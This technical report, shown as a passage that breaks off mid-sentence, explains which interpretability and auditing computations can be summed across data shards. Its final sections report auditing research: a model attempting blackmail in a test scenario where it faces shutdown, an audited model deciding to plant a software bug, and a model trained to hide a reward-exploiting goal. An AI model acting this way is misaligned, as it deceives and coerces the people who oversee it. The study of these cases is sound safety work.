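# Which interpretability and auditing computations can be added up over data, and which cannot

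## What it means for an analysis to add up over data

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Auditing means checking a model for flaws or dangerous tendencies, often on behalf of someone other than its developer. In much of the work in both fields, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records numbers from inside it, and reduces them to a usable summary, such as an average, a ranking or a dictionary of recurring patterns.

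Some of these reductions work even when the text is stored at many sites. Each site computes a total for its own text, and adding the totals gives the same result as processing all the text on one machine. Other reductions require the sites to exchange information, sometimes over thousands of rounds. This difference largely determines the resources needed to study a very large model, and whether an auditor can do so without seeing the underlying data.

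### From text to numbers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, the embedding. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the process, the embeddings then enter an internal channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to, and the model turns the final state of the stream into scores for the possible next tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

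$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step alone. Attention carries information between positions in the same text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position separately. The activation of a token at a layer is that token's part of $h_\ell$, a vector of $d$ numbers, where the width $d$ runs to thousands in large models.

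A token's activation depends on the text around it but not on any other document in the dataset. Anyone with the model and a document can therefore compute that document's activations without needing data from anyone else. Nearly everything that follows relies on this property.

The other raw material is the gradient. Training compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and expresses the mismatch as a number, the loss. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. Gradients contain far more numbers than activations. In a model with a trillion weights, the gradient for each example has a trillion entries, while an activation at one layer has perhaps ten thousand.

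The sums in this report run over tokens and documents. Interpretability researchers often call the residual stream "additive" in a different sense, because its state at a single token is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) derives from this that a researcher can split a prediction into contributions from individual components.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways researchers use these vectors. In reverse engineering, they decompose the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start from a concept, such as deception, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, typically by training a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from the activations. Auditors can use both approaches, for example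 to look for signs of unsafe reasoning that doesn't show in the model's outputs. Both use datasets at almost every step, because a single sentence isn't enough to produce a decomposition or train a probe.

### Why the data lies in shards

A shard is one part of a dataset, held on one machine or by one party. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes how shards arise in industry. When the data is too large for one machine, engineers spread it across several in a way that keeps the system efficient, and the analyst typically has no say in where each record goes. Storing activations makes the data much larger. At a width of 10,000, a billion tokens yield $10^{13}$ numbers from one layer alone, or 40 terabytes at four bytes each. Data can also be split for legal or commercial reasons, as when several hospitals or companies each hold text that they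 are not allowed to share.

Chamandy and colleagues note that when data is sharded across machines, averaging a hundred-dimensional vector is easy, but counting pairs of exact duplicate records is hard because the two records in a pair may sit on different machines.

### Five kinds of computation

Several cases fall between those two extremes. The classification below combines three older ones, from databases, parallel machine learning and the theory of data summaries, and makes finer distinctions than any of them. Let $D$ be a dataset split into non-overlapping shards $D_1$ and $D_2$.

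An additive statistic is a total of one function $\phi$ over all examples:

$$T(D) = \sum_{x \in D} \phi(x), \qquad T(D_1 \cup D_2) = T(D_1) + T(D_2).$$

The analyst fixes $\phi$ before looking at the data. If $\phi(x) = 1$, the total is a count. If $\phi(x) = x$, where $x$ is an activation vector, the total is the vector sum of the activations. If $\phi(x) = xx^\top$, the matrix of all products of two coordinates of $x$, the total is the second-moment total, a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the width. At a width of 10,000, this matrix has $10^8$ entries and takes about 400 megabytes regardless of how many tokens it covers. The raw activations for a billion tokens take 40 terabytes.

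A finishing step is a computation $g(T(D))$ that someone carries out once, on the final total. Dividing a sum by a count to get a mean is the simplest case. The covariance, which is the matrix of average products of centred coordinates, is another:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D} xx^\top - \mu\mu^\top, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D} x.$$

A covariance matrix is computed from quantities that add up across shards (the count, $\sum x$ and $\sum xx^\top$), but covariances do not add up. If one shard holds only the number 1 and another only the number 3, each has variance zero, while the pooled variance is 1. The covariance therefore has to be computed in a finishing step, after the sums are combined. Finding eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches, is also a finishing step. So is solving for the weights of a linear probe by least squares. The shards add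 up $A = \sum xx^\top$ and $b = \sum xy$ for labels $y$, and the weights are then $A^{-1}b$.

Some summaries combine by a rule other than addition. The largest value in two shards is the larger of the two maxima, and the ten largest values overall lie among the two shards' top tens. *Mergeable Summaries* (Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, 2013) defines a method of summarising data within an error $\varepsilon$ as mergeable if some algorithm turns the summaries of $D_1$ and $D_2$ into a summary of $D_1 \cup D_2$ with the same error guarantee and the same limit on size. An earlier merging algorithm for one popular summary of quantiles (such as the median) did not meet this condition. It could double the error to $2\varepsilon$ in a single merge, which made it of little use for combining a thousand shards. Additive statistics of bounded size satisfy the definition trivially, so the cases of interest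 here are the mergeable summaries that are not additive.

Repeated sums are computations in rounds. In round $r$ the shards compute a total that depends on a shared state $s_{r-1}$, and a central update then produces the next state:

$$T_r = \sum_{x \in D} \phi(x;\, s_{r-1}), \qquad s_r = u(s_{r-1}, T_r).$$

Bu, Borkar and colleagues (2012), in *Scaling Datalog for Machine Learning on Big Data*, call this pattern Iterative Map-Reduce-Update. A "map" function processes every data point in parallel with read-only access to the global state, a "reduce" function aggregates the results, and an "update" function issues a new state or stops the loop. A probe trained by logistic regression works this way. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the probe with weights $\theta$ assigns to the label $y = 1$. Each round needs the total

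$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \bigl(y - p_\theta(x)\bigr)\,x,$$

and this total changes whenever $\theta$ changes. The least-squares probe above needed one pass and no second look at the data. Swapping one standard loss function for another has moved the same task, on the same activations, into a different kind.

Last come pairwise statistics and other computations that need the whole dataset at once. For a symmetric comparison $k(x,y)$,

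$$U(D_1 \cup D_2) = U(D_1) + U(D_2) + 2\sum_{x \in D_1}\sum_{y \in D_2} k(x,y),$$

where $U$ sums $k$ over all ordered pairs. The final term compares examples across shards, and neither shard can compute it alone. Not every formula with pairs in it is truly of this kind, though. If $k(x,y)$ is the squared inner product $(x \cdot y)^2$, a line of algebra shows that $U(D)$ equals the sum of the squared entries of the second-moment total, and the double sum has become a finishing step. Pairs are a real obstacle only when the comparison does not factor in some such way into a bounded number of terms.

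### Add first, finish afterwards

Four points are enough to show why the order of operations matters. Shard A holds $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. Shard B holds $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The task is principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction in which the data varies most. Since the four points average to zero, that direction is the top eigenvector of the second-moment total:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

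The top eigenvector is $(1,0)$, which is correct, as the points spread twice as far horizontally as vertically.

Suppose instead that each shard runs its own analysis and sends only the answer. Shard A's answer is $(1,0)$ and shard B's is $(0,1)$. Their average, scaled to unit length, is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is 45 degrees from the correct direction. The squared projections of the four points onto it total 5, compared with 8 for the correct direction. Weighting the two answers by their eigenvalues, 8 and 2, reduces the error to about 14 degrees.

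The failure also occurs beyond toy data. Garber, Shamir and Srebro's *Communication-efficient Algorithms for Distributed Stochastic Principal Component Analysis* (2017) studies $m$ machines with $n$ samples each from one distribution. It gives a case where the averaged eigenvector has an error of order $1/n$ however many machines there are, whereas the error bound for the pooled covariance shrinks with $mn$. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, so eigenvectors from different machines can cancel when averaged. Flipping each one to agree in sign with the first machine's before averaging restores roughly the pooled accuracy, provided that each machine has enough samples. Flipping signs does not help with the four points, because $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular and no change of sign brings them closer. The paper assumes that all machines sample from the same distribution,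 which is not true of shards A and B, and would not be true of a shard of legal contracts and a shard of chat logs.

*A review of distributed statistical inference* (2023) likewise rejects the simple average. It describes a one-round alternative in which each machine sends its few leading eigenvectors and a central machine computes the eigenvectors of a matrix built from them. If that matrix is the average of the projections onto the reported directions, the four points give half the identity matrix, which has the same eigenvalue in every direction. The result doesn't reflect that A's points spread further than B's, because the shards discarded their totals.

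The power method finds the same top eigenvector more slowly, but without sending a full matrix. The centre sends a trial vector to every shard, each shard multiplies it by its own second-moment total, and the centre adds the results and uses the sum as the next trial vector. Starting from $(1,1)$, the successive sums are $(8,2)$, $(64,4)$ and $(512,8)$, whose direction quickly approaches $(1,0)$. Each message contains $d$ numbers, compared with $d^2$ in the one-pass method. Garber and colleagues note that the number of rounds grows with the ratio of the top eigenvalue to the gap between it and the next one. Because the same eigenvector can be computed with either a finishing step or repeated sums, the five kinds classify procedures rather than quantities. Showing that a quantity needs a more demanding kind requires a separate argument that no less demanding procedure can compute it.

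### Why the total must stay small

The definition of a finishing step must also require that the size of the total not grow with the dataset. Without this condition, every quantity that ignores the order of the examples could be computed by a finishing step on a sum, so the classification would not distinguish among them. For example, let $\phi(x)$ be a vector with one slot for every possible example, with a one in the slot for $x$ and zeros elsewhere. The sum then records how many times each example appears in the dataset, which is enough to compute any such quantity.

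Checking that the total has few entries is not enough of a safeguard either, because a single number can encode a whole dataset. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proves that any order-independent function of a set, with elements from a countable universe, has the form $\rho\left(\sum \phi(x)\right)$. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) presents the proof using a sum that is a single real number. If the possible examples are numbered $1, 2, 3, \dots$ and example number $c$ has the value $4^{-c}$, then the set containing examples 1 and 3 has the sum $4^{-1} + 4^{-3}$. In base 4 this is 0.101, and the positions of the 1s identify the examples in the set.

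Wagstaff and colleagues ruled out such tricks by requiring $\phi$ and $\rho$ to be continuous, so that small rounding errors change the result only slightly. Under that requirement, the sum needs at least $M$ coordinates to work for every continuous order-independent function of $M$ numbers, and $M$ coordinates are enough. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) shows that the lower bound also holds when the functions only need to be approximated.

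Even the maximum of $M$ numbers cannot be recovered from a sum with fewer than $M$ components. If the sum determined the maximum, any two sets with the same sum would share their largest element. Subtracting that element's contribution from both sums would leave equal sums, so the same argument would apply to the remaining elements until the two sets were shown to be identical. The sum would therefore determine the entire set, which is impossible because no continuous map can take $M$ free numbers to fewer than $M$ without giving some different inputs the same output. Yet two shards can merge their maxima by comparing one number each, which is why mergeable summaries are treated as a separate category.

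The result is for real numbers, and it applies a little differently to values stored at low precision. An activation coordinate stored in 8 bits has only 256 possible values, so 256 counts form a small additive statistic that gives the maximum, the median and anything else about that coordinate's distribution. Doing the same for a whole vector of $d$ coordinates would take $256^d$ counts. In practice, "bounded" should therefore mean a bounded number of bits, apart from the few extra digits that larger counts require.

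Chamandy and colleagues at Google ran into the size limit when they wanted the uncertainty of an average cost per advertising click. Each user's clicks were scattered over several shards. The correct formula squares each user's total, so the sum has to store a separate total for every user, and there were almost as many users as clicks. They instead computed 1,000 copies of the ordinary total, each with different random weights. They set the weights by hashing the user's identifier, so within each copy all of a user's clicks got the same weight without any communication between shards. The spread among the copies was close to the exact answer. An analyst of activations whose documents are split across shards has the same problem and could use the same method, which replaces an exact total of unbounded size with an approximate one of bounded size.

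### Two older classifications

Database designers had worked out much of this distinction by the 1990s, because they wanted to compute totals from other totals. Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*, sorted aggregate functions into three classes. A function is distributive if its value on the whole dataset can be computed from its values on the parts, as with sums, counts, minima and maxima. It is algebraic if a tuple of fixed size can summarise each part, as with the average (which needs a sum and a count), the standard deviation, or the $N$ largest values. It is holistic if no constant bounds the storage needed to summarise a part, as with the median, the most frequent value and the rank. They observed that the scheme suits parallel databases, where each machine aggregates its own partition and a later step combines the results.

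In the classification by Gray and colleagues, additive statistics are distributive, and statistics computed by a finishing step on totals of bounded size are algebraic. The classification also groups maxima with sums and top-$N$ lists with averages, because a database can combine parts by adding them or by another rule. The difference between adding and other rules starts to matter when the parties do not trust each other, because the standard cryptographic protocols for pooling secret inputs reveal only a sum. The classification also does not account for multiple rounds. The exact median is holistic in one pass, but an analyst can find it by repeatedly counting the values in each shard that lie below a threshold and then moving the threshold. For 32-bit numbers, 32 rounds of halving the range are enough.

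*Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (Chu, Kim and colleagues, 2006) covers computation in rounds. It shows that ten common learning algorithms fit a "summation form", in which each processor core sums over its share of the data and a final stage combines the results. The idea comes from the statistical query model, in which a learner receives approximate averages instead of examples (Reyzin, 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). Rewriting an algorithm in summation form involves no approximation. On two processors, the average speed-up ranged from 1.8 to 2.1 times depending on the algorithm, and on a simulated 64-core machine, neural-network training ran 54 times faster.

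Their ten algorithms include one-pass methods, such as linear regression and PCA, and iterative ones, such as logistic regression, k-means clustering and neural networks. Their complexity analysis covers a single iteration of the iterative methods. That was reasonable for cores inside one computer, where passing the new state around takes little time. Between data centres or organisations, each iteration adds a delay and possibly another negotiation over what to disclose.

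### Where the coupling sits

Covariances add up over data, and k-means clustering and sparse dictionary learning mostly do too within a single round. It is therefore misleading to say that these two methods need all the data together. K-means, which is on Chu and colleagues' list, alternates between assigning points to the nearest of $k$ centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Given the centres, each shard only needs to return a count and a vector sum per cluster. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large dictionary. It trains on gradients, and the gradient of its usual loss is a sum over examples.

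The shards are coupled through the state passed from one round to the next. After round one, the centres or the dictionary depend on every shard. Shard A cannot begin its second sum until shard B's first total has come in, and no function fixed in advance would let A do all its work at the start. Very frequent updates make this dependence worse. Chu and colleagues point out that when a method adjusts shared parameters after each example, every step has to lock the parameters, read them, compute, write and unlock, so they used full-batch updates throughout. For such a method, it is useful to ask how large the shared state is and how many times it must be sent.

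The table classifies the main methods by their usual procedures. A latent is one learned direction of an SAE together with its activation. EK-FAC is a compact approximation of the curvature of a model's loss with respect to its weights.

| Method | What each shard sends | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How often each latent of a finished SAE is active | One count per latent | Additive statistic |
| Difference between mean activations on two sorts of text | Two counts and two vector sums | Finishing step |
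| PCA of activations | Count, vector sum, second-moment total | Finishing step |
| Linear probe by least squares | $\sum xx^\top$ and $\sum xy$ | Finishing step |
| Texts that activate a latent most strongly | The shard's own top $k$, with their values | Mergeable summary |
| Approximate median or percentile of a latent | A quantile summary of the type that Agarwal and colleagues construct | Mergeable summary |
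| Probe by logistic regression | A gradient per round | Repeated sums |
| EK-FAC | Covariance totals, then squared gradients in the eigenvector coordinates that the first pass yields | Repeated sums, two rounds |
| SAE training | A gradient for the whole dictionary per round | Repeated sums, many rounds |
| k-means clustering of activations | A count and a vector sum per cluster, per round | Repeated sums |
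| Exact search for near-duplicate examples | The examples themselves, or codes for them | Pairwise statistic |

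## One-pass sums: means, covariances and averaged Jacobians

Many widely used interpretability methods need only a count, a few vector sums and a few $d \times d$ matrices from the data. These can be computed in one pass over each shard, and the compute needed for the final step does not depend on the amount of text.

### Merging two shards

The covariance follows from the count, the vector sum and the second-moment total, with one subtraction at the end, but rounding error can ruin the result of that subtraction. For example, if a coordinate has mean 5,000 and variance 1, the average of its squares is 25,000,001. The common 32-bit floating-point format can only represent even numbers at that size, so the computed variance is 0 or 2. Further rounding can make it negative, and methods that need the square root of the covariance matrix then fail.

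It is safer for each shard to centre its own data first. Shard A sends its count $n_A$, its mean $\mu_A$ and its scatter matrix $S_A = \sum_{x \in A} (x-\mu_A)(x-\mu_A)^\top$, and shard B does the same. With $n = n_A + n_B$, the exact rule for merging them is

$$\mu = \frac{n_A\mu_A + n_B\mu_B}{n}, \qquad S = S_A + S_B + \frac{n_A n_B}{n}(\mu_A-\mu_B)(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top,$$

and the pooled covariance is $S/n$. To derive it, write $x - \mu$ for a point in shard A as $(x-\mu_A) + (\mu_A-\mu)$. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a shard's own mean sum to zero, and shard A contributes $S_A + n_A(\mu_A-\mu)(\mu_A-\mu)^\top$. Since $\mu_A - \mu = (n_B/n)(\mu_A-\mu_B)$, the extra terms from A and B add up to the correction.

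For the earlier pair of shards that held only the numbers 1 and 3, both scatters are zero, so the pooled variance comes entirely from the correction, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$. The rule subtracts one mean from another, but never one huge total of squares from another. A single example is a shard with zero scatter, so a machine can also use the rule within a shard, merging examples one at a time as it reads them.

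The merged triple carries the same information as the plain totals, but triples from different shards can't simply be added, because the correction multiplies one shard's mean by the other's. If the parties use a protocol that reveals only sums, they can instead agree in advance on a reference vector $c$ near the mean, for instance from a public sample, and total $(x-c)$ and $(x-c)(x-c)^\top$. These totals can be added across shards, and the final subtraction involves only small numbers.

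### How a few tokens can dominate a covariance

Accurate arithmetic does not help if a few examples supply most of the total. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that transformer hidden states have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Squaring the activations, as a covariance does, increases the largest ones' share of the total.

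Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens, and the activation at the first position has length 100 while the others have length 1. The first token adds 10,000 to the sum of squared lengths and the other 999 tokens add 999, so the first token contributes 91% of the total. Subtracting the mean hardly changes this, since the outlier moves the mean only about a thousandth of the way towards itself. If the large activations point the same way in every document, PCA will return their direction as the top component regardless of what the documents are about.

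In GPT2-small, an early language model, the activation at the first position has an unusually large norm. When Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) applied the method from *The Local Interaction Basis*, which starts from PCA, to this model, the leading direction indicated little more than whether a token came first in the text. Sequence position explained about 97% of the variance along the first four directions.

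The same outliers distort methods that divide by the covariance, but in the opposite way. These methods give little weight to a direction in which the data seems to vary enormously, even if that direction carries useful information in ordinary tokens.

The usual remedy is to leave out the tokens that cause the problem. Ostrow and colleagues skipped the first 16 positions of every text when they fitted their matrices. Skipping fixed positions and scaling every activation to unit length can both be part of the fixed function $\phi$, so the result is still additive. But dropping the longest 0.1% of all activations first requires a round of communication between shards to find the cutoff.

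### Directions from group means

PCA finds directions without labels. If a researcher can sort the examples into those that show a concept and those that do not, there is an even simpler calculation. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, define the steering vector for a concept $c$ as the difference of two mean activations,

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=0],$$

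where $C$ records whether the concept is present. Adding a multiple of $s_c$ to the activations while the model writes strengthens the concept in its output, and subtracting it weakens the concept.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this idea to character traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes their use in settings such as the Dictator Game, where a player decides how much money to share. To measure a trait, the researchers average the layer-20 activations over a response's tokens and take the inner product with the persona vector. To steer, they add a multiple of the vector at the same layer. Because an inner product is linear, the average trait score over a million responses equals the score of the average activation. An analyst who kept only the sum of these averaged activations can therefore compute average scores for persona vectors created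 later.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on mean activations. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. For every combination of role and grade with at least ten responses, they averaged the activations over the response tokens. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model, which were the inputs to the PCA.

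Fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards were at one end of the first principal component, and roles like reviewer and consultant were at the other. The model's default Assistant persona was almost at the reviewer and consultant extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the mean default activation minus the mean of the fully played role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the difference of means over PCA for other models, because the direction of greatest variance may not separate the Assistant from other characters. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses without degrading capabilities.

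All of this can be computed at the end from at most 551 counts and vector sums, two for each role and one for the default persona. The judge grades each response separately, so each shard can grade its own responses, but the ten-response threshold applies to the pooled counts. The shards also have to keep the roles separate, because Lu and colleagues average over role vectors, which gives each role equal weight however many responses survived. That average can't be recovered from a single pooled sum.

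### Probing and erasing with the same totals

A least-squares probe uses the covariance as well as the means. For a yes-or-no concept that holds in a share $p$ of the examples, the cross-covariance between activation and label is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

so the probe's weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. This is the difference of means, corrected for how much the data varies in each direction. If the class means differ by $(1,1)$, and the variance within each class is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the probe points along $(0.01, 1)$. It almost ignores the noisy coordinate.

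The same covariance can be used for any number of concepts, and each new concept adds only a count and a vector sum. Subtracting one shard's totals from the pooled totals gives the probe that would have been fitted without that shard. The left-out shard's totals then give the probe's squared error on data it was not fitted to. Cross-validating squared error therefore takes no second pass over the data. Measuring the probe's classification accuracy does take a second pass, because accuracy depends on which side of a threshold each example falls.

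Researchers also use these totals to remove a concept, so that they can see whether the model relied on it. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation, or equivalently when the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{xz}$ between activations and labels is zero. Many edits achieve this. LEACE is the affine one (a linear map plus a constant) that moves the activations least in mean squared distance:

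$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}, \quad P = (W\Sigma_{xz})(W\Sigma_{xz})^{+}.$$

Here $^+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. Multiplying by $W$ whitens the data, meaning that it gives every direction unit variance. $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, $W^+$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result. For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance, with $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, it reduces to

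$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction is the reading of the least-squares probe, up to scale, and the eraser subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that a common steering method, which removes an activation's projection onto the steering vector, is the special case of LEACE for data with zero mean and identity covariance. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, so the method still makes their class means equal but changes them more than necessary.

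Other erasers use the same totals or small additions to them. SPLINCE, a 2025 successor to LEACE, also requires the cross-covariance with a chosen task to stay unchanged, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains. *MANCE* (2026) addresses a gap in LEACE. Two classes can have equal means but different covariances, which a nonlinear probe can use to recover the concept. The closed-form step in *MANCE* removes the top two eigenvectors of the difference between the class covariances. This requires one second-moment total per class and no second pass over the data, because an affine map changes a covariance in a known way. The rest of *MANCE* is an iterative loop that targets any remaining nonlinear trace, and no fixed set of second moments is enough for that.

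LEACE needs several rounds when researchers apply it throughout a network, a procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. Concept scrubbing erases the concept at each layer in turn. Each edit changes the activations at the next layer, so the shards have to compute new totals for every layer.

### Adding gradients: the Local Interaction Basis

A direction in which activations vary a lot may have no effect on what the model does next. Bushnaq and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to fix this by combining activation statistics with gradient statistics. (K-FAC, an approximation of loss curvature, also combines the two.)

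Bushnaq and colleagues first run PCA at each layer, drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest. They then compute Jacobians, matrices of the rates at which each output of a function changes with each input. Here the inputs are directions in one layer and the outputs are features in the next. They stack the Jacobians from all data points into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors, the input directions ranked by how strongly they affect the next layer. These vectors are the eigenvectors of the $d \times d$ matrix $\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)$, which can be summed across shards without gathering the data in one place. The method works backwards from the output, and each layer's Jacobians refer to features already chosen for the next layer, so it needs one round of sums per layer.

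The basis did well on small networks. In a ten-class image classifier, it captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, whereas PCA spread it over several. It helped little on the language models GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, where its features were no easier to interpret than principal components. In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions between features in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. They concluded that the method in its current form does not apply to large language models.

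One possible reason is that the method takes its directions from the eigenvectors of a $d \times d$ matrix. This gives at most $d$ directions, all at right angles after whitening, but a language model may represent many more concepts than it has dimensions. Second moments alone cannot identify more than $d$ concept directions.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the Jacobian itself instead of its square. They wanted to find which words an activation disposes the model to say, immediately or later in the text.

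A small nudge to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer state at that position and every later one. Write $z_{t'}$ for the final-layer state at position $t'$. For small nudges, the Jacobian $\partial z_{t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ gives the shift there. In a single prompt, this matrix mixes the model's general dispositions with the particular use it is making of a concept at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over source positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

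$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p,\; t \le t'}\bigl[\,\partial z_{t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}\,\bigr],$$

where $p$ runs over the prompts. The result is one $d \times d$ matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and pass it through the model's own final steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the state into a score for every token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is the list of top-ranked tokens. The older logit lens uses the same formula, with the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$.

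The lens is strictly a one-pass sum, since each prompt's Jacobian depends only on that prompt and the model. Each shard can send the sum of its Jacobians over all pairs of positions, along with the number of pairs. The published pseudocode sums over later positions, but the formula averages over them. For prompts of equal length, such as the 128-token sequences that Gurnee and colleagues used, this difference only rescales the matrix, and the normalisation removes the scale. Parties with prompts of different lengths would have to agree on a weighting.

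Each token also has its own lens vector, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the linearity of averages to show that this vector is exactly the steepest first-order steering direction for its token across contexts. Averaging the token's direction over prompts gives the same vector as computing it from the averaged Jacobian, which is not true of eigenvectors.

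### How many contexts the lens needs

A backward pass from one coordinate of the final state gives one row of the Jacobian at every layer. Computing the full Jacobians for one prompt therefore takes $d$ backward passes, where $d$ is the width of the state. At a width of 10,000, a thousand prompts take ten million backward passes.

Far fewer prompts are enough. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 and tested how well the lens recovered unspoken intermediate steps, such as the middle link in a two-step factual question. With as few as 10 prompts, it beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. More prompts helped modestly. This little data would fit on any machine, so the main practical benefit of additivity is that many machines can share the backward passes.

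The appendix also compares ways of combining the Jacobians, which are sometimes heavy-tailed. Gurnee and colleagues tried dropping positions with outlying norms within a prompt, dropping whole prompts with unusually large Jacobians, and taking the median of each matrix entry across prompts instead of the mean. Only the filter within a prompt keeps the computation a one-pass sum. Dropping whole prompts requires an earlier pass to set the cutoff, and an exact median cannot be computed from a sum of bounded size. The variants performed about equally well, so the plain mean loses little.

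Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found a larger benefit from selecting positions. They measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions, and a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs linked a token to itself or its near neighbours. Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the top 10 to 20% of positions significantly improved its readings. This filtered lens is still additive if positions are ranked separately within each prompt.

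### From the lens to J-space

Gurnee and colleagues often want a short list of active concepts instead of a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so they approximate an activation as a sum of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. They call the set of all such sums J-space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so without the limit on the number of vectors, an activation would have many equally good decompositions.

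Decomposing activations into lens vectors is a separate step from the additive computation, because it needs the finished lens and is nonlinear. Decomposing an average activation doesn't give the average of the decompositions. But each example can be decomposed independently, since the dictionary of lens vectors is already fixed, so each shard can decompose its own activations and count how often each token appears. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, has to learn its dictionary from the data over many rounds. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same decomposition to directions instead of single activations, to find which words a direction makes the model more likely to say.

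Gurnee and colleagues report that J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the model's activations beyond what random directions would explain.

### What the lens found in Claude models

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, *Soccer* was high in the lens reading just before it answered. When they swapped the lens vectors for *Soccer* and *Rugby*, it answered "Rugby". When they asked it to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed *nine* at intermediate layers and *seven* at later ones.

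To test whether J-space has a special role, the researchers split each concept's representation into the part inside J-space, which accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of its variance, and the rest. In swaps like the *Soccer* one, swapping the part inside J-space brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder.

Several of the experiments bear on auditing. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. As the model read, the lens showed fragments of *leverage* and *blackmail*, along with *fake* and *fictional*. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for words expressing awareness of a test. The rate at which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. During a pre-release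 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one. The lens showed *panic* when it made this decision and *fake* at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

They also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that aim. The words *reward* and *bias* appeared in its lens readings even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". These words never appeared in a comparison model's readings without the hidden aim, and the logit lens did not reveal them.

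The lens has clear limits. It is uninformative in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it simply shows the next word. It also only covers concepts that are single tokens. For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" from one-pass sums of activations alone. For each of about 12,700 words $w$, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it, and the word's vector is

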